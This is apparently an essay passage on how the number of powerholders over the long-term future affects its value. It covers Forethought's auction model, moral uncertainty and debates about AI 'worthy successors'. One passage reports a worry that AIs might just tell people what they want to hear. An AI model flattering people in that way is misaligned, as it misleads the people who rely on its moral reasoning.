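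Preventing war would only require people to agree that nobody may attack anyone else or build the means to do so. Preventing a space race is harder, because enforcement has to travel with the probes. Hanson's million-year government prevented one by making everyone alike, but every probe could instead carry an AI that respects registered claims and lets owners decide what to do with their stars. Threats are the hardest to prevent, because a law against them has to define harm, and people who disagree about whether digital minds can suffer will disagree about that definition too. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that a legal system that could reliably prevent threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone.

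The enforcer could also turn on the people it protects. If one country adopts a ruinous system today, its people can leave, other countries can overtake it, and their success can inspire reform. Bostrom points out that none of this would help under a bad singleton, since there would be nothing outside it. A good singleton might therefore keep many different societies within it. Shared control of the enforcer would reduce the danger, but a few people might still seize it.

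However, Bostrom's argument for a singleton is partly an argument against a single controller. One of the disasters he wants a singleton to prevent is a single state, group or person gaining a decisive technological lead and taking everything. A shared government set up in time could stop that and divide the benefits more equally.

The contest to become sole controller could also cause the war that sole control is supposed to prevent. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force would bring losses and risks while opponents still had significant power, though trying to stop one would also do so in some situations. Fearon's commitment problem is at its worst here, because a country that is about to lose all say in the future has very little reason to put off fighting.

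Suppose the contest carries a one-off 10% risk of ending civilisation, after which the risk is zero. Shared power with a constant risk of 0.1% a year would reach the same cumulative risk after about 105 years, and the total would keep rising. But if shared power carried a 5% risk in its first century and the risk halved each century after that, the total would stay just under 10% forever. Better monitoring, more reliable agreements and the settlement of many star systems that are hard to attack could each make the risk fall in this way.

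## How does expected value change with the number of powerholders?

Having more powerholders increases the potential gains from trade but also the danger of conflict. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses a simple model to look for the best number. In the model, N powerholders drawn at random from humanity divide up the universe, and the model estimates how much of the attainable value they achieve on average.

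### Bodhisattvas, rivals and easygoers

Powerholders come in three types. Bodhisattvas hold the correct values and want to fill as much of the universe as possible with many kinds of flourishing beings. Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves, untouched wilderness or a different idea of flourishing. Easygoers want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and care little about anything further away.

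Suppose all of them bid for space in an auction. The easygoers push up prices in and around the Milky Way but leave the distant galaxies cheap. Bodhisattvas and rivals, who are equally rich on average, split those galaxies. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future is worth B/(B + R) on a linear view, because nearly all galaxies are distant and the rivals produce nothing of value with theirs. If there are no bodhisattvas or rivals, the future is worth roughly zero.

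Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen powerholder is a bodhisattva, and q the chance that they are a rival. Then N independent powerholders are all easygoers with probability (1 − p − q)^N. Otherwise, at least one person bids for the distant galaxies, and each such bidder has a p/(p + q) chance of being a bodhisattva. On average, bodhisattvas therefore get that fraction of the galaxies, however many bidders there are. The expected value of the future is

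V(N) = p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

If bodhisattvas and rivals each make up 1 in 10,000 people, the expected value is 0.0001 with one powerholder, 0.09 with a thousand, and 0.43 with ten thousand. The ceiling is 0.5. Up to a point, each extra powerholder raises the chance of including a bodhisattva. After that, adding more only makes the split between bodhisattvas and rivals more predictable.

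### Adding destroyers

On this model alone, adding powerholders never does any harm. Forethought therefore adds a fourth type, the destroyer, who can ruin everything alone. A destroyer might value rapid expansion for its own sake and start a wasteful space race, or threaten to destroy the universe in order to extort concessions. One destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero. If each powerholder has a chance d of being one, then

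V(N) = p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − d − p − q)^N]

The first term in the brackets is the chance that there is no destroyer, and the second is the chance that everyone is an easygoer. When all the rates are small, setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of powerholders:

N* ≈ ln(1 + (p + q)/d) / (p + q)

With p and q still at 1 in 10,000 and d at 1 in a million, expected value peaks at 0.48 with ln(201)/0.0002, or about 27,000, powerholders. The peak is broad, and any number from about 8,000 to 220,000 gives an expected value of roughly 0.4 or more.

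### Guessing the rates

Nobody has measured how common bodhisattvas are, so Forethought estimates it by multiplying three guesses. Between 0.1% and 50% of people might be committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing good. Of those, 10–50% might reflect in the right way, and of those, 1–100% might start from the right moral intuitions. The product ranges from 1 in a million people to 1 in 4.

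The best number of powerholders depends heavily on where the true rates fall in that range. If bodhisattvas and rivals are each 1 in 4, and destroyers 1 in a million, the best number is about 20. If all three are 1 in a million, it is about 550,000. The destroyer rate matters less. With bodhisattvas and rivals each at 1 in 10,000, raising the destroyer rate from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000 only lowers the best number from about 50,000 to 5,500.

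The right-hand column of the table shows the expected value averaged over the uncertainty in p and d, with every order of magnitude in each range equally likely and q kept equal to p. The range for d is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, which Forethought uses and describes as a wild guess.

| Powerholders | Expected value with p = q = 1 in 10,000 and d = 1 in a million | Expected value averaged over the guessed ranges |
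|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 1 million | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 8 billion | 0 | 0 |

The average peaks at around 20,000 powerholders. It gives a single controller a much higher expected value than the fixed rates do, but about 96% of that value of 0.02 comes from cases where more than 1 person in 100 is a bodhisattva. Between ten powerholders and a thousand, each tenfold increase adds about 0.09 to the expected value. So a coup that leaves ten people in charge is much worse than a rise in inequality that leaves power with ten thousand, which is why Forethought thinks coups by small groups are especially important to prevent.

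### Why the recommended range is higher

Forethought weighs several models and estimates that the best number of powerholders is 10,000 to a million. Without destroyers, the search for bodhisattvas is a reason to increase the number to about 100,000 or a million, provided that rivals are about as common as bodhisattvas. With destroyers, the best number is about 10,000. Funding goods that everyone values a little is a reason to increase the number to about a million.

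Having more powerholders could also improve their reflection in two smaller ways. Having equals who disagree with them may keep powerholders from surrounding themselves with flatterers, but most of that benefit comes from the first ten to a hundred people. A powerholder with a rare moral view might also use AI to develop it and persuade others of something they had missed. This second benefit ends once the group includes what the essay calls a superreflector, someone who has AI build the best case for every known value system and invent millions of new ones. If between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people would do that, increasing the number of powerholders beyond about 10,000 adds little.

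Forethought suspects that the best number is above the range the models give. The models leave out that concentrated power is unfair and that many routes to power tend to favour bad people. They also assume that the correct moral view is linear, whereas a view with diminishing returns would probably strengthen the case for diversity. Finally, they assume that one person can destroy everything, which the essay considers rather unlikely.

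Unfairness affects these estimates only if unfairness itself makes the future less valuable. Bad selection affects them directly, because if people who seize power are worse than average, as Davidson argues in work for Forethought, p would be lower for a usurper than for a random person.

### When there are many rivals

Adding powerholders cannot raise the expected value above p/(p + q). This ceiling is 0.09 if rivals are ten times as common as bodhisattvas, and 0.01 if they are a hundred times as common. Forethought thinks the two types might be similarly common, because both care about distant galaxies and can use vast resources.

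Forethought guesses in *Convergence and Compromise* that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. That guess is much less hopeful, and it implies that about a tenth of all people have linear preferences. If 1 in 10,000 people are bodhisattvas, nearly all of that tenth are rivals, and the ceiling on expected value is only 0.001, ten times what a single controller gives. With destroyers at 1 in a million, the best number of powerholders falls from 27,000 to about 110.

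The two guesses differ by a factor of 500 in how much value shared power could achieve. The more pessimistic guess may be closer to the truth, since people whose modest wants are satisfied may start to care about things they can never have enough of. Forethought acknowledges this could happen and says a few bodhisattvas would add little if more than 10% of powerholders were rivals. The best hope would then be a good that nearly everyone values at least a little.

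### If nobody can trade

In the comments on Forethought's forum summary, a reader called OscarD objected that shrinking a random group of powerholders increases the variance without changing the expected value. A small group is less likely than a large one to include anyone with the correct moral view, but if it does, that person holds a larger share of the power.

If people can't trade, expected value doesn't change with the number of powerholders. Each of N powerholders keeps 1/N of the galaxies, so the expected share that goes to bodhisattvas equals the fraction of people who are bodhisattvas. If that fraction is 1 in 10,000, a single controller has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a best feasible future, while a million powerholders would almost certainly produce a future worth about 0.0001 as much. The expected value is about 0.0001 in both cases, but only the single controller has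 any real chance of producing a mostly-great future.

Trade breaks the tie because it makes the first bit of power in good hands worth more than later bits. In the auction, with many powerholders and rivals at 1 in 10,000, raising the proportion of bodhisattvas tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, increases the value of the future only from 0.5 to 0.91. When returns diminish, a reliable small share of power is better than a tiny chance of a large one. MacAskill replied that this was the argument he had meant to make.

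Even a small chance that trade works can make expected value much higher with many powerholders than with one. Suppose p and q are both 1 in 10,000, there are no destroyers, and trade has a 1% chance of working, with everyone keeping an equal share if it fails. Ten thousand powerholders then give an expected value of about 0.0044, 44 times as much as a single controller.

Moorhouse suggested that more powerholders might help even if value doesn't have diminishing returns, because each member of a very small group has fewer chances to trade. He added that he had not thought this through.

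Even with trade, the number of powerholders that maximizes expected value may not maximize the chance of a mostly-great future. Suppose rivals are 2 in 10,000, twice as common as bodhisattvas, and there are no destroyers. With 7,500 powerholders, the expected value is 0.30, and there is about a 19% chance that bodhisattvas outnumber rivals and the future is mostly great. With 100,000, the expected value rises to 0.33, but the chance of a mostly-great future falls to about 3%, and the future will almost certainly be worth about a third of the best.

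### People who think alike

The formula treats each powerholder as an independent draw from humanity. Suppose a thousand employees of one AI company seize power, but they belong to ten groups whose members would all reach the same values. They then count as only ten draws, so with p and q at 1 in 10,000, their expected value is 0.001 rather than 0.09. If all thousand think alike, their expected value is the same as a single controller's. Forethought considers this a major limitation of the model and thinks it matters most for small groups. Capital owners, for example, would probably be more varied than the staff of one AI company.

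A group could also be unusual in a good way. If bodhisattvas and rivals each made up 1 in 100 of some community, a hundred independent people from it would do as well as ten thousand drawn from the whole world. But anyone planning a takeover could wrongly convince themselves that their friends were such a community.

Much greater convergence would change the result. Suppose 60% of people would become bodhisattvas after reflection and 10% would become rivals. A single controller would then give an expected value of 0.6, three powerholders would give 0.83, and no number could give more than 0.86. If one person in a million were a destroyer, the best number of powerholders would be about a dozen. Someone who expects this much convergence has little reason to worry about how many people hold power, except that a single controller might be among the 40% who don't become bodhisattvas.

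### Could one person destroy everything?

In the model, destroyers are the only reason that having fewer powerholders is ever better, so it matters whether they could exist. The most extreme possibility is vacuum decay. Space may be in a state that is stable for now but not the lowest in energy. If so, a large enough disturbance could start a bubble of the lower-energy state that expands at almost the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. *Destroying the universe* gives about a 90% chance that we live in such a state, but only about a 25% chance that even a galactic civilisation could trigger the decay on purpose. Doing it with the resources of one solar system looks very unlikely.

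If there is a 75% chance that destroyers are harmless, the best number of powerholders under the table's fixed rates rises only slightly, from 27,000 to about 34,000. But the expected value of giving power to all eight billion people rises from zero to 0.375. Having too many powerholders therefore loses about a quarter of the value, while having only one still loses nearly all of it. Even vacuum decay would not destroy everything, because the expansion of space would carry some settled galaxies out of the bubble's reach.

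Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, is much more worried. He lists other possible dangers to a whole galaxy, including self-replicating machines that hunt down civilisations and strange matter that converts ordinary matter on contact. He argues that if any of them is possible, the chance that somebody eventually sets it off approaches 100% as time passes and the number of independent actors grows. The model doesn't include this effect, because it draws each person's type only once. If each actor had a one-in-a-billion chance per century of causing such a disaster, a civilisation with 27,000 independent actors would last about 3.7 million years on average, far less than the lifetimes of most stars.

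However, those actors need not be the people who divided up the universe. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* quotes Ord's point that 100 billion settled star systems would together face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. A single controller who let all those systems develop independently would face the same danger, while a million powerholders who shared one effective inspection system might avoid it. Forethought expects powerholders to anticipate the problem and demand verifiable commitments before they let a potential destroyer leave the solar system.

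However, well-meaning powerholders can also cause catastrophes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that when several well-meaning people can each take a step alone, using their own judgement, someone will take it more often than is best. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that a catastrophic experiment is safe. If ten people can each run it, the chance that somebody does is about 10%, and with a hundred people it is 63%. Requiring everyone's agreement would remove most of this risk without reducing anyone's share of the galaxies.

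### If the correct view isn't linear

The model's results also depend on value being linear in resources. Suppose instead that a bodhisattva with a few galaxies could achieve nearly all the attainable value. One bodhisattva among the powerholders would then be enough for a near-best future. If each powerholder had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a bodhisattva and no chance of being a destroyer, a group of 10,000 would have a 63% chance of including at least one bodhisattva, and a group of 27,000 would have a 93% chance. This result supports Forethought's expectation that diminishing returns strengthen the case for diversity.

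But on the most easygoing views, a single controller with ordinary, easygoing values would probably capture most of the attainable value, so adding more powerholders would make little difference.

Moorhouse pointed out in his reply to OscarD that views with diminishing returns to good things are usually more sensitive to bad things, and that the amount of bad might also grow with the number of actors. If one star system full of misery is enough to spoil the future, anyone who would create one counts as a destroyer. If 1 person in 1,000 would do so unless stopped, the chance that a group includes no such person is 37% for 1,000 powerholders and about 0.005% for 10,000. On such a view, the ability to prevent cruelty matters far more than the number of people who share power.

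## By whose standard is a future judged?

How much of the attainable value a single controller would capture depends on the standard used to measure it. A future shaped by ten thousand powerholders can also look close to ideal or almost certainly ruined, depending on how much one star system full of misery matters. People who seem to disagree about controllers may only be using different standards.

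One could judge a future by the true morality, if there is one, or by the values one would hold after careful reflection. One could also use the values of the actor who controls it, those of whoever lives in it, or some combination of the values of people alive today.

### Three futures

In the first future, a controller builds a common-sense utopia around the Sun and never expands. In the second, a controller who is sure that only pleasure matters fills every reachable galaxy, including the Milky Way, with happiness machines. In the third, many powerholders bargain, and they make the Milky Way a common-sense utopia and split the other galaxies equally between happiness machines and people with rich lives of friendship and discovery.

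The scores below are based on invented assumptions. On the easygoing view, a common-sense utopia around one star is worth 0.8, one filling a galaxy is worth about 1, and happiness machines are harmless but worth nothing. Of people alive today, 98% hold this view and 1% hold each of the two linear views. Everyone living in any of these futures is delighted with it.

| Standard | Common-sense utopia | Cosmos of bliss | Negotiated division |
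|---|---|---|---|
| Linear view, only bliss matters | 10⁻²² | 1 | 0.5 |
| Linear view, only rich lives matter | 10⁻²² | 0 | 0.5 |
| Easygoing view | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Whoever made the future | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Whoever lives in it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of people alive today | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The true morality has no row because it could be any of the first three views, and so could the reader's own values after reflection. The cosmos of bliss is the best of the three futures on one linear view and worthless on the other, although both views favour settling every galaxy. The negotiated division never scores much below 0.5, but only because supporters of both linear views took part in the bargaining. If the correct view favoured a kind of mind that none of the powerholders wanted, the division would also be worth almost nothing.

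A future divided through bargaining does worse by its makers' standards than a cosmos of bliss does by its controller's, because the bargainers have to give something up and the controller doesn't.

### Two standards that are too easy to meet

If a future is judged by its controller's present wishes, a controller with obedient AI and no rivals will nearly always do well. Someone who wants shrines to themselves can fill the universe with them and score close to 1. By this standard, almost any controller, including a terrible one, would capture most of the attainable value. A controller who fell short could even edit their own desires until they were satisfied. This result might interest someone who is thinking of seizing power, but it gives nobody else a reason to welcome the outcome.

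What the controller would want after long reflection is a harder standard to meet, though it is still only one person's. A controller who made themselves permanently certain of a religion in their first year in control might lose nearly all the attainable value, judged by the values they would otherwise have reached.

A ruler who can design minds can design the inhabitants to approve of their future, so their approval would be evidence of the ruler's skill rather than of how good their lives were. This is a problem for letting the inhabitants judge, even though asking them seems fairer. The ruler's choices also determine who exists to be asked, so the people who would have lived in the negotiated division have no say about the cosmos of bliss. Counting only approval that nobody engineered would require separating engineering from upbringing, and it isn't clear where to draw that line, since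 parents and schools also shape what people want.

Even without manipulation, a world in which everyone gets what is best for them could fall far short of the attainable value. Forethought points out that people who care only about their own lives have no reason to create additional happy ones, and might create digital servants with poor lives. Some things, such as the beauty of nature, may be valuable without being good for anyone. The best experiences might be possible only for minds very different from ours. A bat can't find out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat, so self-interest would not lead anyone to create such experiences. These points matter a lot on a linear view. On easygoing liberalism, the inhabitants' satisfaction is most of what matters, provided that nobody tampered with it.

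### Truth, reflection and the people alive today

If there is a true morality, it is an obvious candidate for the standard. Bentham's Bulldog argues that a true moral claim is by definition about something worth caring about, so anyone whose wishes conflict with it should change their wishes. Someone who wants to drink from a glass they don't know is poisoned has a reason not to, because they wouldn't want the drink if they knew more. An environmentalist might reply that they care about forests, not "whatever is best". Bentham's Bulldog thinks few people believe in moral facts but don't care about them. That may be true of what people say, but it fits poorly with the same essay's observation that people often keep doing things they believe are wrong.

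The practical difficulty is finding out what the true morality is. In 2026 a reader asked Moorhouse whether AIs might lack a moral sense that people have. He replied that he saw no strong reason why AIs couldn't reason about morality as people do. But he thought it was "not crazy" to worry that AIs would just tell people what they want to hear, because it is much easier to train a skill when there are many uncontroversial answers to learn from.

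Judging by one's own reflective values avoids the question of whether moral facts exist. Some readers of Forethought's drafts expected that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what they want. If they are right, this standard would, for them, come close to everyone's combined values. Forethought has doubts about that expectation because reflection could change both the readers and other people enormously, and it compares the readers to a six-year-old who is certain of staying best friends with a classmate forever.

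A clear advantage of judging a future by the values of people alive today is that no controller can raise the score by creating new minds that approve of it. But this standard counts animals and future minds only as far as present people care about them.

Combining people's values also requires a method. Forethought distinguishes giving people what they want from pooling their judgements about what is right. Suppose 101 people each have an independent 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no moral question correctly. The majority will be correct about 98% of the time, so everyone should follow it if the aim is to find the truth. But if the same people are saying what they want, the 40 or so people in the minority have a reasonable claim to a share of the galaxies.

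The result also depends on whether people reflect first. Bentham's Bulldog imagines that, after reflection, 50% of people accept the total view, 30% accept a person-affecting view (roughly, that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone) and 20% accept a critical-level view. If there were no moral facts, an AI would then decide as a parliament split in those proportions would. A survey today could not produce such a parliament, because most people have no settled view about population ethics.

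### Judging without knowing which view is right

Someone who is unsure which moral view is correct could average a future's scores across the views, weighted by how likely each view is to be correct. Forethought tries this with three utilitarian views, each given a probability of one third. Value has no limit on one view, only an upper limit on another, and both an upper and a lower limit on the last. If a best feasible future is worth 1 and extinction 0 on all three, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the unlimited view and 0.8 on the other two. Its average value is

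(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.53

So it just passes the threshold for a mostly-great future, although on one of the views it is nearly worthless.

But this calculation assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view. Each view determines only how large one gap in value is relative to another on that same view, so the views themselves don't justify this assumption.

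Forethought compares two plans to show how much the exchange rate matters. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future. The worst feasible future is worth −10,000 on the view with only an upper limit and −1 on the other two.

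| How the plans score | Cautious plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Upper limit only | 0.77 | −999 |
| Upper and lower limits | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Average, with the best future worth 1 on every view | 0.53 | −333 |
| Average, with the unlimited view's scores multiplied by 10,000 | 167 | 1,667 |

The multiplier in the last row comes from comparing the views in pairs. Misery counts in proportion to its amount both on the unlimited view and on the view with only an upper limit, so the worst future should be equally bad on both, at −10,000. On the unlimited view, the best future is as good as the worst is bad, so it is worth 10,000. The two views with an upper limit value good futures the same way, so they can share a scale there. With this scaling, the ambitious plan goes from far worse than extinction to ten times as good as the cautious one. Forethought also tries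 scaling the views so that the scores on each have equal variance. The two plans then score about the same, with the cautious one slightly ahead.

Setting the best future at 1 on every view means that a linear view gets less weight when the universe turns out to be larger. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. On a linear view, this made the best possible future more than a billion times better. Someone who kept it at 1 would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices such as whether to save a fixed number of lives. The size of the universe seems a poor reason to ignore a moral view, especially one on which a larger future can be proportionally better.

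In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose that moral theories share a universal scale that doesn't belong to any one of them. If they are right, the exchange rate between theories has a correct value, but people still have to find it.

Forethought tentatively concludes that linear views should usually count for more when all the options are better than extinction. If so, anyone who gives those views a reasonable probability will end up with a fussy standard. But this reasoning could lead to fanaticism again, this time about moral theories. The figure of 0.0001 for common-sense utopia is generous, since on a linear view it might be worth only 10⁻²². If the views have to agree on how good common-sense utopia is, the stakes on the linear view become almost 10²² times higher, and even a one-in-a-trillion probability that it is correct would decide almost everything. Forethought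 also mentions a possible way to avoid this. Before learning what the universe is like, a supporter of unlimited value would want the most influence in possible worlds where far more value is attainable than in this one, so the view might deserve little influence here.

Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid the exchange rate by dividing resources instead of averaging scores. Philanthropists already divide billions of dollars roughly this way.

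Some views take so few resources to satisfy that they may deserve a small share even if they are probably wrong. Suppose someone gives the easygoing view a 1% chance of being correct and a linear view the other 99%. Setting aside one galaxy in 20 billion for a common-sense utopia lowers the score by at most 5 × 10⁻¹¹ if the linear view is right, and raises it from about 0 to about 1 if the easygoing view is right. This is worth doing unless the stakes are more than about 200 million times higher on the linear view. Forethought recommends such small shares, but notes that their importance depends on the exchange rate between views.

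### Is a fraction of the best the right measure?

The gamble method requires every future to be better than, worse than or exactly as good as any gamble. Some goods may not be comparable in this way. Suppose someone can't rank a free society against a gamble with a 40% chance of a universe of bliss and a 60% chance of extinction. If the two were equal in value, any improvement to the free society would make it better than the gamble, so if the person still can't rank them after a slight improvement, they weren't equal. Gambles with a range of chances of bliss, perhaps from 20% to 70%, might be neither better nor worse than the free society. The society's value would then have no exact figure, and "did the controller capture most of the value?" would have no answer. Forethought sets such views aside, but calls the assumption that everything is comparable "very substantive" and thinks it needs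 more study.

The fraction of attainable value that a future captures also tells us little about how good life in it is. On a linear view, a common-sense utopia would score 20 billion times higher if humanity could reach only the Milky Way, though nobody in it would live any differently. The score measures missed opportunity, so one can accept a score of 10⁻²² and still think the future would be wonderful.

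Aiming for the best future could also lead people away from good ones. The political philosopher Gaus (2018), discussing his book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, describes a comparison between reform and mountain climbing. Altitude is how just a society is, and horizontal distance how much it differs from the ideal. A society that heads for the highest peak may first have to become less just. As *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) explains, Gaus thinks people must therefore choose between fairly certain improvements nearby and an ideal they are much less sure about.

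As an invented example, suppose society is at 0.10, and modest reforms have a 90% chance of raising it to 0.15. The expected result is 0.145. Putting one person in charge lowers the value to 0.05, where it stays unless that person produces a best feasible future. This is the better gamble only if the chance of success is above 10%. The fraction measure leads to the right choice here, so Gaus's objection is to trusting anyone's estimate of that chance, or their picture of the peak, rather than to the measure itself. According to the same introduction, Gaus thinks people who share one outlook can see few alternatives, while more diverse societies see more but disagree about what they are looking for. By that reasoning, a single controller would be badly placed to find the peak.

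A reader raised a similar objection with Moorhouse in 2026, using his own comparison with sailing to an island. The reader asked why people shouldn't improve the ship if they will probably miss the island anyway. Moorhouse agreed that the comparison leaves out what life is like on board, and that the value of the voyage might depend on its route. He also found it "decently plausible" that the strategy most likely to produce a great future would have a lower expected value than others. His example was a strategy of centralising power massively and hoping that whoever holds it decides well.

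He doesn't recommend such strategies. He thinks that asking whether an action makes a great future more likely is a rough way to estimate its expected value, and that even the action with the highest expected value may be wrong. He hopes that aiming for great futures and improving ordinary ones will mostly require the same actions, and notes that concentrating power looks bad for both.

One could count a takeover's unfairness and lack of consent as part of the outcome, but how much they matter then depends on one's view of value. Suppose that taking away everyone's say is as bad as losing a whole common-sense utopia. On a linear view, this lowers the future's value by a fraction of only about 10⁻²², while on an easygoing view it could remove most of the value. Alternatively, the need for consent could limit what anyone may do, however good the result. A lack of consent then wouldn't lower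 the future's score, but a high score wouldn't justify the takeover.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks voting may be valuable only because of the decisions it leads to. On that view, handing power to wise AIs could benefit billions of digital minds for every human who lost a say, so the benefits would outweigh the loss. But anyone who trusted their own judgement enough could use the same argument to justify making themselves ruler, so if consent matters only for its results, it offers little protection against people who are overconfident about those results.

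### Must a great future stay human?

In the same 2026 discussion, Moorhouse described a disagreement about what a great future could look like. One view, which he called "humanity forever", holds that great futures carry on recognisably human values, and that a future run by AI successors might contain nothing people care about, even if the successors reflected deeply and did nothing people find offensive. Others think great futures must be radically different from the present, perhaps even in who lives in them. His example was the "worthy successor" idea of Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market research company. Moorhouse thinks both sides want to prevent obvious catastrophes but may disagree profoundly about what should come next.

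TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports that Faggella defines a worthy successor as a being that surpasses all of humanity in intelligence, capability and ability to survive, and "(subsequently)" in moral value. Faggella's podcast series, which ended with *Joscha Bach*, is about which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future. It is doubtful that moral value follows from greater abilities, because a machine could outthink and outlast humanity without feeling anything, and on many views it would then have no moral value of its own.

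*Superhuman Moral Standing* offers more careful arguments that successors could matter more than people do. It outlines three ways a being's life might deserve priority over a human life, as a human life does over a frog's. The simplest is for the being to have much more of something that already counts, such as the capacity for happiness. This argument applies a standard that many humans already accept. Someone with a humanity-forever view could accept that standard too and still object to a successor whose merits no human could recognise.

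Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, take a position between the two. They argue that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that people should protect it from extinction. But they think that if extinction became likely, it might be useful to envision a successor that could preserve this value and hand it down. Yudkowsky similarly finds strange minds acceptable if their civilisation inherited its values from humanity, even without a threat of extinction.

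Bentham's Bulldog doubts that the future can stay recognisably human without locking in present values, which would be like the ancient Egyptians imposing theirs on every later society. Without lock-in, values will drift over long periods until the future seems alien anyway. This is a good argument against trying to preserve today's values exactly, but a weaker one against someone who would accept almost any change, so long as people or their descendants chose it.

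The two sides could also divide the territory. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that humans keep the solar system and much else nearby, while reflective AIs decide how to use the rest of the cosmos. Like other moral trades, this could give both sides nearly everything they want, but it might fail if the best use of space turned out to horrify people, such as creating vast numbers of lives barely worth living. Such a division also requires each side to have some power. A single controller could keep successors out of every galaxy if it held a humanity-forever view, or leave humanity with nothing if it believed in worthy successors.
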